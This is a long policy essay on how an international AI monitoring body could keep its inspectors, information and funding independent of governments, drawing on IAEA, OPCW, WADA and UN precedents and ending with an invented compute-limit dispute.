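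Governments have more to gain from a few senior posts than from many junior ones. This may be why the United States cared about the OPCW's deputy director-general in 2002 and about Amano's senior appointments in 2009. Under a UN General Assembly rule, a senior official's successor should generally come from a different country. But the NYU Center on International Cooperation reports in *Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments* that several UN departments have each repeatedly had heads from the same country since 2007. France, for instance, has long held the top peacekeeping post, according to Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024).

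Research has measured countries' influence in the UN Secretariat by the senior posts their nationals held. Investment in diplomacy was the most reliable predictor of that influence. Wealth, democracy, military spending and foreign aid also mattered, but less. A medium-sized country can therefore gain senior posts by building a good diplomatic service, without a large army or economy.

This research describes who gets the jobs, but not what they do in them. A French head of peacekeeping may be completely impartial, and a government may campaign for a post mainly for prestige. An official's nationality is at best a warning sign, and less informative than who pays her and where she expects to work next.

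A multinational staff can still protect a monitoring body. UNMOVIC found that because its inspectors came from so many countries, Iraq could not plausibly accuse every team of a hidden agenda. Inspectors from countries without weapons programmes lacked some technical experience, but they brought other skills and sometimes questioned the specialists' judgements.

### Hiring people who can inspect an AI company

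*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the IAEA's tools for possible use on AI. Whichever tools an AI monitoring body chose, it would need people who understood how companies train and test their models. Most of those people work for AI companies or national AI safety institutes. Belfield argues that international oversight could concentrate on the five to ten largest developers. That would make inspection manageable, but many of the best candidates would then have worked for a company they had to inspect.

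Pay would be the first obstacle. In 2024 the OPCW offered an experienced inspector about $9,962 a month, or roughly $120,000 a year, to lead missions, according to its vacancy notice *Inspector (P-4) Rehire*. In 2026 it advertised for a head of its verification division at about $15,952 a month, or $191,000 a year, and reopened the vacancy to attract more candidates, according to *Director, Verification (D-2)*. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much, often partly in shares.

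An AI body probably couldn't match those salaries, but it may not have to. Some people would accept less for work they found interesting and important, as many already do at national institutes. But relying entirely on such people would be unwise, and ordinary UN pay scales would make recruitment much harder. An AI body could ask its members to approve higher salaries, like those of ABACC's officers.

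Borrowing staff from AI safety institutes would be much cheaper, and governments would probably offer them free of charge. UNSCOM got into trouble by accepting staff on these terms. A British or Chinese tester who spent a year inspecting foreign laboratories and then went home would have learned things about rival models that her government badly wanted to know. Companies would have good reason to fear this and might show inspectors as little as possible.

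Under MIRI's two-power draft, American and Chinese inspectors openly work for their own governments, so each side can decide how to protect its secrets. The problem at UNSCOM was that people who were supposed to work for the UN were also working for somebody else. An AI body that promises independence would have to require experts from national institutes to resign before joining, or at least keep borrowed staff away from confidential information.

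Former company employees may own shares in their old employer, and would then lose money if they found that one of its models was dangerous. The body should require them to sell those shares and bar them from inspecting that company for a few years. Barring them from inspecting its competitors too would leave them with almost no one to inspect, because the leading developers all compete with one another.

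It would be better to let former employees of AI companies inspect competitors in mixed teams. Like ABACC's inspectors, someone who had worked for a rival would have a reason to inspect thoroughly, and a colleague with no ties to the industry could check that the inspection was fair. The inspected company would still worry about trade secrets, so the body would need strict confidentiality rules and a way to punish violations.

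Inspectors would also need jobs after they leave. An AI body could copy AMLA's temporary ban on some jobs, but a ban that covered every large AI developer would put many specialists out of work. A narrower ban could cover only the companies an inspector had inspected in the previous two years. The body should pay former inspectors while the ban lasts, because otherwise few people could afford to take the job. A year's full pay would add 25 per cent to the salary cost of an inspector who had served four years, and about 14 per cent for one who had served seven.

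The OPCW's seven-year term limit may be too long for an AI body's technical specialists. Someone who left an AI company in 2019 would have missed most of the development of today's models, unless she had kept up through her inspections. But skills such as interviewing reluctant engineers and noticing gaps in records go out of date much more slowly. An AI body could give technical specialists terms of three or four years and let the people who lead inspections stay longer.

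A roster like UNMOVIC's could fill the remaining gaps. Academics and retired engineers could train in advance, and the body could then employ them on short contracts for particular inspections. The roster should exclude people who currently work for a developer or a national institute, even though many of the most up-to-date experts do.

The body would also need its own computers and testing software. If a national institute supplied both the software and the engineers who ran it, other inspectors would have to trust that the software did only what the institute claimed, as UNSCOM had to trust the technicians who maintained its cameras.

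## Access to sites and sources of information

A monitoring body can hire all its own inspectors and still depend on governments for most of its information. The state under inspection keeps the records, controls access to the sites, and can object to particular inspectors. Other states supply satellite images and intelligence, often to serve their own interests. The IAEA has dealt with this problem for decades. Its basic rule is that a state may keep its own accounts of its nuclear material, but the agency must also take its own measurements.

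### The state keeps the accounts and the agency measures

*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972) is the model for safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under paragraph 7, each state sets up a national system to account for its nuclear material. The agency verifies that system's findings, and its checks must include "independent measurements and observations", a phrase that also appears in the later agreement with Brazil and Argentina.

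A plant's books give the amount of material that should be there. The agency compares this with the amount that is there:

*unaccounted for* = (*opening stock* + *received* − *sent out*) − *physical stock*

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 40 and sends out 30, it should have 110. If its containers hold only 108, two kilograms are unaccounted for, perhaps because of theft, a spill or measurement error. An operator hiding a theft could report a physical stock of 110. Inspectors therefore do their own counts and measurements of items such as fuel rods and containers, as Nuclear Engineering International describes. They can also take duplicate samples, use their own instruments and seals, and arrange for analysis of standard samples whose contents the agency already knows.

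A state with a good national system receives fewer inspections. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the agency can routinely use at most 30 × √*E* inspector-days a year or 450, whichever is greater, where *E* is the amount of material, weighted by enrichment. Above 450 days, the limit therefore only doubles when the amount of material quadruples. Within the limit, the agency decides how often to visit based partly on how well the national system works and how independent it is of the plants' operators. The agency must still take measurements even if the national system is excellent.

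This lets a monitoring body use a national implementing body without trusting it. An AI safety institute could test a model and report the results, and the monitoring body could then repeat a random sample of the tests. The table gives the chance of catching at least one false result if the institute reports 100.

| False results out of 100 | Tests repeated | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
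| 5 | 20 | 68% |
| 5 | 45 | 95% |
| 1 | 20 | 20% |
| 1 | 45 | 45% |

Random checks are good at catching widespread cheating but bad at catching a single false result, which could be enough to hide a dangerous capability. So the body should always repeat the most important tests, along with a random selection of the rest. It could also borrow the idea of the standard sample by giving the institute a model with a planted dangerous skill and checking whether the institute's tests find it.

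Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the AI rules of the European Union, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' own figures for the computation used in training. None of the three had an independent technical way to check those figures.

### When a state turns inspectors away

The IAEA needs a state's consent for each inspector it sends. It proposes a name, and the state has 30 days to reply. The state can also object at any later time, and the agency must then propose somebody else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the director general can take the matter to the Board. After UNSCOM, a government would understandably want some say over who enters its laboratories.

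In 2010 Iran used this right to reject two inspectors who had recently been in the country, saying that their reporting was incorrect, according to Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *IAEA chief calls on Iran to reconsider rejection of inspectors* (2010). Amano, then the director general, expressed full confidence in both.

Iran's withdrawal of inspectors' accreditation in September 2023 did more damage. It removed about a third of the agency's core group of experienced inspectors for Iran, including enrichment experts, according to Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*. Grossi called this use of Iran's right "disproportionate and unprecedented". The Jordan Times reported that Iran's foreign ministry said it was retaliating for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain. If so, the inspectors lost their accreditation over Iran's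 dispute with those four governments, even though they worked for the agency.

Both cases could make other inspectors more cautious, especially specialists whose careers depend on access to one country. An AI treaty could limit each state to a few refusals a year and delay the effect of each refusal by a month, so that it could not stop an inspection the body had already announced.

In 2025 Iran went much further than refusing individual inspectors and suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) by law. The law, which took effect on 2 July, required approval from the country's Supreme National Security Council for every future inspection, according to Cyprus Mail's *Iran enacts law suspending cooperation with UN nuclear watchdog* (2025). It also banned new surveillance cameras and reporting to the IAEA, and Iran expelled the inspectors two days later, according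 to Stimson Center's *Iran begins nuclear standoff by suspending cooperation with IAEA*. In September Iran said it would suspend its new agreement with the IAEA on resuming inspections because UN sanctions were returning, as Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reported.

The agency stopped all its field work in Iran in February 2026, when the war resumed. By November it had returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, around the start of June and again in September. Its guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, but by November it had not verified Iran's stockpile for 17 months.

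Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also said it was committed to resuming its obligations when conditions allowed. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster.

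The timing supports Najafi's account of how the interruption began. Inspectors had planned to visit the new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, and the bombing started that day. Reuters reported that the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is. A government that expects more air strikes also has a reason not to disclose where it keeps its uranium, particularly to an agency that reports to a Board that includes the United States.

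But under the model agreement, if unusual circumstances require a state to restrict access for longer, the state and the agency must promptly find another way for the agency to do its job. A war might therefore justify delays, escorts or remote cameras, but 17 months without any check on the stockpile is much harder to justify. An AI body could face the same dispute if a country came to see its own data centres as military targets.

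### Intelligence from other governments

Ordinary inspections cover the sites a state has declared. To find undeclared sites, a monitoring body often needs a tip, and the governments with the best intelligence are rarely neutral.

The IAEA's 1993 dispute with North Korea is a fairly good example of how to handle access to sites and information. North Korea had declared a small amount of plutonium, which it said came from a single round of reprocessing in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste and found that the two could not have come from the same batch. Hans Blix, then the director general, compared them to two gloves that don't match (IAEA 1993). The samples suggested that North Korea had reprocessed fuel several times and had more plutonium than it admitted.

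The agency then turned to satellite pictures from a third party. A speaker in an oral history from PNNL, an American government laboratory, recalls that intelligence agencies still controlled such pictures at the time. In September 1992 agency officials visited two sites that they suspected of holding nuclear waste, and ruled one out. The other appeared to be a one-storey military building, but pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. Pictures from that autumn showed workers covering another suspected waste site with earth and planting trees on it.

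When the agency formally asked to inspect both places in February 1993, North Korea refused, saying that they were military sites and that the agency had used information from a third party. North Korea later accused agency officials of joining a hostile country's plot, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The agency replied that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore the pictures. Blix's staff showed them to the Board in a closed session, and the Board backed the request without a vote.

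The agency used the pictures mainly to decide where to look. It wanted to take samples at both sites, and those samples might have proved the intelligence wrong. The Board's 1 April finding of non-compliance was also based on North Korea's refusal to give access, so it did not depend on what the pictures seemed to show.

The file on Iran's suspected weapons research relied much more heavily on intelligence. Amano's November 2011 report drew on more than a thousand pages of documents supplied by member states and on information from more than ten governments. It described work on detonators and on fitting a warhead to a missile. Iran called the documents forgeries. For years it also complained that it could not answer them properly, because the governments that supplied some of them would not let the agency give Iran copies.

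Amano's staff judged the information credible overall because it was consistent across sources and fitted what they had learned from their own inspections and interviews. Krawec explains that, more generally, the agency compares what a state declares, what inspectors collect and all other information, including open sources and tips from other states. In a report to the Board, the IAEA (2013) maintained that its safeguards conclusions are independent and based on the secretariat's "own findings".

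This kind of checking can expose a fake document. In March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that documents the United States had passed on, describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger, were not authentic. Checking can also support a good tip from an interested party. In 2018 Israel's prime minister publicly accused Iran of hiding nuclear material at Turquzabad. Inspectors later found uranium particles there, which are much better evidence than his speech.

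Cross-checking is a poor defence against selective evidence. A government that wants to see Iran condemned has little reason to hand over a document that clears it, and inspectors can't test a document they have never seen. Information from ten governments may also come from one original source. A monitoring body could reduce these risks by recording where each item came from, asking suppliers for contrary evidence, and making no finding on intelligence alone. Some of these precautions would annoy the suppliers, who might then share less.

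### Confidentiality and the Douma dispute

The IAEA's model agreement forbids the agency to publish what it learns from inspections, with narrow exceptions. Without such a rule, companies and governments would be unlikely to let inspectors in. Iran raised the issue of confidentiality again in November 2026, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. But secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether an agency's managers have pressured their staff, as the OPCW discovered after an attack in Syria.

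Dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, on 7 April 2018. The OPCW's fact-finding mission reported in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. The mission could not name the attacker, but its account of two gas cylinders found at the scene mattered because the rebels had no aircraft that could have dropped them.

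In May 2019 an internal engineering assessment by the OPCW inspector Ian Henderson leaked. Henderson thought the cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than fallen from an aircraft. Later that year WikiLeaks published an email in which another inspector complained that an edited version of an early report misrepresented the facts. Russia and Syria treated the leaks as proof that the OPCW had suppressed evidence.

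The OPCW appointed outside investigators, who concluded in February 2020 that both men had broken confidentiality rules. Fernando Arias, then the director-general, stood by the fact-finding mission's conclusions. He said that Henderson had not belonged to the mission and had worked with incomplete information, and that the other inspector had left before the mission did most of its analysis. Henderson disputed this description of his role.

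The inquiry was about the leaks, so it did not settle whose engineering analysis was right. The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team later examined that question, including whether the scene had been staged, and concluded in 2023 that a Syrian helicopter had dropped the cylinders. This is substantial evidence against Henderson's view, but it was unlikely to satisfy people who distrusted the secretariat, because the team was part of it. Bustani, the director-general whom the United States had removed in 2002, was among those who asked the OPCW to hear the dissenting inspectors.

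A hearing would probably have served the OPCW better than an inquiry into the leaks alone. An AI monitoring body could let any inspector attach a written dissent to a report, and ask outside scientists with access to the confidential evidence to review the dissent. The body could then send their conclusions to every member state. If the dissent was wrong, the reviewers could explain why, and the inspector would have less reason to leak it.

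### Sending the data to every member

The organisation preparing for the nuclear test ban treaty has a simpler defence against such suspicions, because it gives its members the raw data. Its network is planned to have 321 stations, some to detect explosions underground, underwater and in the air, and others to sample the air for radioactive particles. The stations send their readings to a data centre in Vienna. Any state that has signed the treaty can receive both the readings and the secretariat's analysis, and many states have their own specialists to study them.

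Under the treaty, member states judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion. If the secretariat overlooked a test or gave in to pressure to ignore one, a sceptical government could make its case from the same recordings. Small countries may lack the experts to do this, but they can ask a university or compare the analyses of several governments.

The network still depends on the countries that host its stations. After an explosion at a Russian missile test site in August 2019, several Russian stations that measure radioactivity stopped sending data. A Russian official said sending it was voluntary. The other members could at least see the gap immediately, whereas a state that withholds a document from a confidential file may never be caught.

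An AI body could not fully copy this arrangement. Earthquake recordings contain no trade secrets, but a model's weights are extremely valuable, and detailed results from a test of biological weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon. The body could still send every member less sensitive data, such as electricity readings from large data centres and summary test scores.

### What an AI body could find out for itself

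Krawec assesses how feasible an AI version of each of the IAEA's 24 tools would be, and discusses three in detail. A tool that is easy to set up can still leave a monitoring body just as dependent on others for its facts. The table adds two tools from Ansari, who rates technical readiness.

| Tool | Who supplies the facts | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | The body collects public material | High feasibility (Krawec) |
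| Voluntary reports | Developers | Medium feasibility (Krawec) |
| Hardware inventories | Developers or data centre operators | Low feasibility (Krawec) |
| Power monitoring | Electricity meters or heat images | Usable now for rough detection (Ansari) |
| Meters on AI chips | The chips | Needs research and development (Ansari) |

The open-source database is the easiest to build, because it needs no government's permission. The IAEA's version automatically collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the entries by hand. An AI version could also track patents and chip shipments. It would give a monitoring body material that no single government had selected, and might reveal that a company had bought far more chips than it declared. But it would contain little about a developer that disclosed little about its work.

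Voluntary reports would add detail, but a developer could omit anything it wanted to hide. The reports would be most useful as claims for the body to check against other evidence.

Power monitoring would let the body take its own measurements. Infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, without anyone entering the country. But Ansari warns that electricity use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published the method's false-alarm rate. Classifiers that also use signals such as network traffic have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work.

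Meters built into chips could be much more precise. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to get them into enough chips. Until then, inspectors would have to rely on cruder methods.

Krawec gives hardware inventories a low rating mainly because no central body can compel developers to submit them. A treaty could create a monitoring body with that power, and the inventories would then become one of its most useful tools. Each data centre would declare its chips, as a nuclear plant declares its uranium, and inspectors could count a random selection and compare the total with sales records and electricity use. Inspectors would still need access to the models, because they can't tell from the number of chips in a building what a model trained there can do.

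## Funding, and whether formal independence survives in practice

Inspectors, computers and repeated tests cost money every year, and most of it comes from the governments being monitored. International organisations usually charge each member an assessed contribution, which is a compulsory share of the budget. Many also accept voluntary contributions, often for a purpose the donor state names. A government can put pressure on an organisation by paying its compulsory share late, and can steer its work through voluntary contributions.

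### When the largest members pay late

A few member states provide much of the funding. The United States and China together provide 45 per cent of the IAEA's annual budget (Carlson and Tilemann, *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, 2026) and 42 per cent of the UN's regular budget (GZERO Media, *The UN's "major donor syndrome"*, 2026). The OPCW bases its dues on the UN's scale, adjusted for differences in membership (OPCW decision, 2025). The American share at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) is 22 per cent (FAO, *Regular Programme Contributions*, 2026).

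The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which oversees the rules against doping in sport, depends much less on one country. The United States is its largest payer but provides only about 6 per cent of its budget, according to Steptoe's *US Tensions with WADA Continue Against an Olympic Backdrop*.

Multiplying a missing payment's share of the annual budget by twelve gives the potential damage in months of work that the payment would have covered.

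| Organisation | Payment | Share of budget | Months of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | American and Chinese dues | 45% | 5.4 |
| UN regular budget | American and Chinese dues | 42% | 5.0 |
| OPCW | Money missing in November 2026 | 25% | 3.0 |
| FAO | American dues | 22% | 2.6 |
| WADA | American dues | 6% | 0.7 |

The IAEA expects members to pay their dues in full within thirty days of its request, or by the start of the financial year if that is later, but many don't. Unpaid dues reached €124.2 million, nearly a third of what the agency had charged for 2025, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*. By June 2026, more than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not paid for the year. The director general warned that the agency's money would last only until mid-August, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International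 Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

The only penalty for late payment is that a member more than two years behind loses its vote, so a large payer can be a year late every year and keep its vote. Carlson and Tilemann call the American and Chinese delays "bullying behaviour", but they don't identify anything either government demanded in return.

The OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget in November 2026, largely because the United States had not paid. The OPCW might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026).

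These arrears look more like a general policy towards international organisations than an attempt to punish one agency for its findings or change its conclusions. The United States has fallen behind at many organisations, including some that make no findings about weapons. By the end of August 2026 it had paid the FAO nothing for the year and owed it $156 million plus €102 million. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) reported that the State Department had described two of the agencies facing limits as directly advancing American national security. Still, an agency head waiting for the money has a reason to avoid annoying Washington, whatever its motive.

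Late payment can make an organisation smaller. AZERTAC (2025) reported that in late November 2025 the United States and Russia had not paid their UN dues for the year, while China had paid in full on 29 October. Total arrears were about $1.59 billion. The UN's 2026 budget abolished 2,900 posts, and the American delegate praised it as leaner, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. The arrears were not the only cause, since the UN was already trying to cut costs, but an organisation short of cash can't easily refuse cuts.

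A UN rule made matters worse by requiring the organisation to credit unspent money to its members, even when it had underspent because some of them had paid late or not at all. The General Assembly changed the rule in the summer of 2026, according to Onmanorama (2026).

### Gifts with a purpose

From the 1980s, a group of mostly Western donors pressed UN agencies to accept budgets that rose only with inflation, and later budgets that didn't rise at all. With inflation at 3 per cent a year, a budget frozen for ten years buys about a quarter less by the end. Over the same decades, the IAEA gained members and took on difficult inspections in Iraq and Iran. It covered the shortfall in its budget with voluntary contributions, many from the United States and, more recently, China. Carlson and Tilemann warn that these contributions can give donors "disproportionate influence over the organisation's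 priorities".

A donor can gain this influence without asking anyone to change a finding. Suppose an AI monitoring body can afford ten data centre inspections a year, and the United States offers to pay for ten more, all in Asia. Even if every inspection were honest and accurate, the body would probably find more violations in Asia than elsewhere. Cost-free experts raise the same problem, because the donor chooses which skills the body gets.

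If the body refused all such gifts, it would have to give up useful work. A better rule would let it accept them for training and research but require it to pay for inspections only from compulsory dues. MIRI's fifteen-seat draft comes close, since it invites voluntary contributions for safety research and similar work.

### What the United States gained by not paying WADA

The United States deliberately withheld money from WADA during their dispute and stated its demands in public, which makes the tactic's results easier to judge.

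The dispute began with Russia's doping scandal, after which the first Trump administration asked the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) for reforms and considered making American dues conditional on them. Congress later let the White House drug policy office withhold the money, according to KSL's *Squabble grows as US government holds back 2024 funding*. Americans grew angrier over the case of 23 Chinese swimmers who had tested positive for a banned substance before the Tokyo Olympics. WADA accepted the Chinese regulators' explanation that the swimmers had taken it by accident, according to Pells (2026), in *The World Anti-Doping Agency wants to ban Trump and U.S. government officials*.

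The Biden administration withheld $3.6 million from the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) in 2024, and the second Trump administration withheld slightly more in each of the next two years. A law signed in February 2026 blocked payment until WADA accepted an independent audit. WADA's president, Witold Bańka, refused and listed the audits it already had, according to the Associated Press' *At Olympics, anti-doping watchdog WADA rejects audit demand* (2026).

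By late November 2026 the United States owed WADA $11.4 million and the dispute was unresolved. WADA had cut travel, left posts vacant and reduced research funding (Mile A Minute, *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million*, 2026). The Olympic movement matches what governments pay, so each unpaid dollar could cost WADA two. WADA's risk committee now considers finances its biggest risk (Carveth, *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist*, 2026). But other governments made additional contributions (eNCA, *WADA shrugs off USA withholding dues*), and WADA approved an 8.5 per cent budget increase for 2027.

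The United States also lost influence inside WADA. In 2024 its representative on the executive committee led the opposition to a proposed rule to penalise governments that did not pay. The United States no longer had a seat when the proposal returned in March 2026. The new version could have barred officials of non-paying governments, including the American president, from major sporting events. WADA put off the decision.

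In November 2026, WADA's board addressed one concern about national agencies by restricting the role of a host country's anti-doping agency in planning tests and choosing which athletes to test at its own Games. Years of American criticism may have contributed to this change, but the rule could also restrict the American agency at the Los Angeles Olympics. Withholding money had achieved nothing on the main demand, the audit, after almost three years. The result might be different at an organisation that relied on the United States for a quarter of its money.

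### How to survive a missing payment

An AI monitoring body could limit how much any one state pays. If it used the FAO's scale but capped every share at 10 per cent, the United States and China would together pay 20 per cent instead of 42, and the other members would have to pay about 38 per cent more. Some governments would object to subsidising the two leading AI powers, but the cap would mean that those two could not easily close the body.

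A reserve would be simpler. The IAEA's secretariat wants to increase its reserve to one-twelfth of the regular budget, a plan the European Union supports in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5*. That would cover one month of spending, or a year's dues from a member with a share of about 8 per cent. A body the size of the OPCW would need about €21 million to cover three months of spending. It could spend that money only once, so a reserve protects better against late payment than against a government that never pays.

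The body could also suspend a member's vote after six months of arrears instead of two years. This would work well against most countries, but the United States and China might leave if they lost their votes.

### What Lall found in 53 organisations

In *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), the political scientist Ranjit Lall tried to measure the gap between formal and actual independence in 53 international organisations. He scored each organisation's formal autonomy and actual autonomy on the same six items.

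| Item | Score |
|---|---|
| Staff propose new policies | 0 or 1 |
| Staff draft the annual budget | 0 or 1 |
| Staff prepare the agenda for the governing bodies | 0 or 1 |
| How the governing bodies decide | 1 for majority voting, 0.5 for a supermajority, 0 for unanimity |
| Contributions from sources other than states | 0 to 1 |
| Income the organisation earns itself | 0 to 1 |

He based the formal score on each organisation's treaty, charter or rules of procedure. For the actual score, he surveyed the heads of all 53 organisations about the first four items and took the last two from financial statements.

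The correlation between the formal and actual autonomy scores was 0.35, which means that differences in formal autonomy accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in actual autonomy. The two scores differed, even after rounding, in almost four-fifths of the organisations, and in about 40 per cent of those cases they differed by two points or more.

Lall calls the correlation statistically insignificant, which is odd, because a correlation of that size among 53 cases would normally be significant. His regressions, which control for size, age and other differences between organisations, support his conclusion better. In them, an extra point of formal autonomy was associated with only about 0.12 extra points of actual autonomy, and the margin of error included zero.

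Two other things predicted actual autonomy much better. One was an alliance with well-resourced outside groups, such as charities or businesses, that shared the organisation's aims. Allies can lobby governments that interfere and help replace money those governments withhold. The other was technical work, which governments find harder to direct because they can't easily foresee how a proposal will affect them. Organisations whose staff did their own research scored about 0.7 points higher.

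He illustrates this with two food agencies that have similar formal independence. Under the FAO's rules, the director-general can propose programmes and members can decide most questions by majority vote. In practice, committees of government delegates propose the main policies, and members almost always decide by consensus, which gives each of them a veto. Rich countries have also delayed or withheld dues since 1980.

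The World Food Programme has kept more of its freedom. During the Cold War, its staff won approval for projects in Soviet allies such as Cuba and Vietnam despite informal US opposition. It works with about 1,250 non-governmental organisations, some of which later helped persuade the US government to stop opposing the purchase of food aid near where it was needed.

### Would the same things protect an AI monitoring body?

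Doing highly technical work should help an AI monitoring body stay independent, but governments with their own AI safety institutes would understand that work much better than most governments understand food logistics. The influence of the United States and China would be the hardest to limit, because they have the most expertise.

Finding allies would be harder. Universities and independent research groups could defend the body, but few have much money. AI companies have plenty, and Lall's index would count their donations as a gain in autonomy because the money doesn't come from states. But the donations would give these companies an obvious way to capture the body that inspects them. A compulsory levy on every large developer would be safer, because no company could stop paying when it disliked a finding.

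His index also leaves out many of the protections that matter most to a monitoring body, such as a ban on instructions, a recusal rule, a fixed term for the director-general and protection against dismissal. The weak correlation is therefore a good reason to distrust formal rules in general, but it doesn't show that these particular rules fail.

Lall's 2023 book, *Making International Institutions Work*, covers 54 institutions and adds case studies in global health. He again attributes autonomy to strong alliances, but also to "discreet governance tasks", according to the University of Oxford's *Dr Ranjit Lall's book proposes new theory*. The second factor is less encouraging for a monitoring body. Its routine inspections may attract little attention, but a finding against a major power would attract a great deal.

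### Informal control by powerful states

Lall draws on Randall Stone's 2011 work on informal control of international organisations. As Lall presents it, powerful states often interfere to protect their core foreign policy interests, even when this makes the organisation less effective. They can also take back authority they had agreed to delegate.

If Stone is right, a monitoring body's record in ordinary cases is a poor guide to how it will behave in an important one. Suppose a body makes a thousand routine findings without interference, then softens one because the United States or China objects. Its record would look 99.9 per cent independent, but the softened finding might concern the most dangerous model. Similarly, the OPCW's first director-general served almost five years before the United States had him removed.

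Surveys can easily miss such cases. The head of an organisation can truthfully answer that the staff draft the budget and the agenda, even if a phone call from a powerful government changed the year's most important report. Heads may also not want to admit how much governments interfere.

Measures of performance have a similar weakness, because a monitoring body could score well on them while getting its findings wrong. Lall found that actual autonomy went with better performance in five of six comparisons, while formal autonomy didn't clearly do so in any. But his performance scores came from five donor governments' assessments, mostly of organisations that work on development, health and similar subjects. *Decision-making in international organizations* (Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues, 2021) instead measures how much policy an organisation produces.

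### Lessons from five security agreements

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) study agreements much closer to a possible AI treaty. They compare the IAEA, the OPCW, the US-Russian START treaties on nuclear weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms exports. They describe the purpose, powers and governance of each, and at least one case of suspected non-compliance.

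The START treaties are the closest precedent for a two-power AI agreement. American and Russian officials inspected each other's weapons sites and settled disputes by consensus in a joint commission. This worked for years, until Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. ABACC could face a similar breakdown if relations between Brazil and Argentina ever go bad.

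The Wassenaar Arrangement also requires consensus, which has allowed Russia to obstruct updates to the lists of controlled goods. The other members can't expel Russia because the arrangement has no expulsion procedure.

The Biological Weapons Convention has a support unit of three full-time staff and no inspectors. From 1973, the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 employees, and Western governments learned its scale only when scientists defected. Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement will need strong verification. That seems right, though the Soviet Union might have refused to join a convention that required inspections, or might have hidden the programme from inspectors.

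They also recommend strong technical expertise, some extra power for the leading AI states, and shared benefits to encourage others to join. But they don't compare the five agreements' budgets or test whether staff were free from pressure. The cases help identify ways an agreement can fail, but five are too few to tell how likely each failure is.

### Nobody assigned the rules at random

Governments choose the rules of international organisations for their own reasons, and those reasons may also affect how the organisations behave. Organisations with different rules may therefore differ in other ways too, unlike the treated and untreated patients in a randomised medical trial, who are otherwise similar on average.

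Governments may give an organisation more freedom when they care less about its work. They gave the World Food Programme considerable autonomy partly because they expected food aid delivered through an international body to be politically harmless. If governments rarely interfere with such an organisation, the low stakes may explain its freedom better than its alliances do. The same alliances might not protect a body that could stop an American or Chinese company from releasing its best model.

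Good performance can also lead to autonomy, because successful organisations attract allies and governments may trust them with more freedom. Lall tried to address this by using technical complexity to predict autonomy, then testing whether the predicted autonomy was associated with good performance. The results still supported his theory. But the method works only if technical complexity affects performance through autonomy alone, which he accepts he can't verify. Technical organisations might also perform better because they recruit better staff, for example.

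Imprecise measurement could make formal rules look less useful than they are. If the scores for formal and actual independence each had a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.35, the figure Lall found. Formal rules would then account for 25 per cent of the variation in actual independence, not 12 per cent.

Studying one organisation before and after a rule change would avoid some of these problems, because its members and work stay roughly the same. The European Banking Authority's 2020 recusal rule is a good candidate, but the authority would need to bring enough findings to a vote to allow a comparison.

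## One disputed AI finding under four designs

No international body has yet had to decide whether a state broke a limit on AI training, so this section uses an invented case. It applies four designs to the same facts and the same divided governments, so that any difference in outcome comes from the design.

### The invented case

Arden, an imaginary country with several leading AI developers, has joined a treaty that limits any single training run to 10^26 arithmetic operations. One of its companies owns a data centre with 50,000 AI chips. Arden's AI institute certified that the company's latest training run stayed below the limit. International inspectors then visited and reported that the run had exceeded it.

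The amount of computation in a training run is

*operations* = *chips* × *operations per chip per second* × *seconds of training*

The H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 990 trillion operations per second. This figure comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the full text of MIRI's two-power draft. If Arden's chips manage 40 per cent of that speed during training, together they do 2 × 10^19 operations per second and pass the limit after 58 days.

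| | Days of training | Operations | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arden's institute | 40 | 0.7 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Inspectors | 90 | 1.6 × 10^26 | No |

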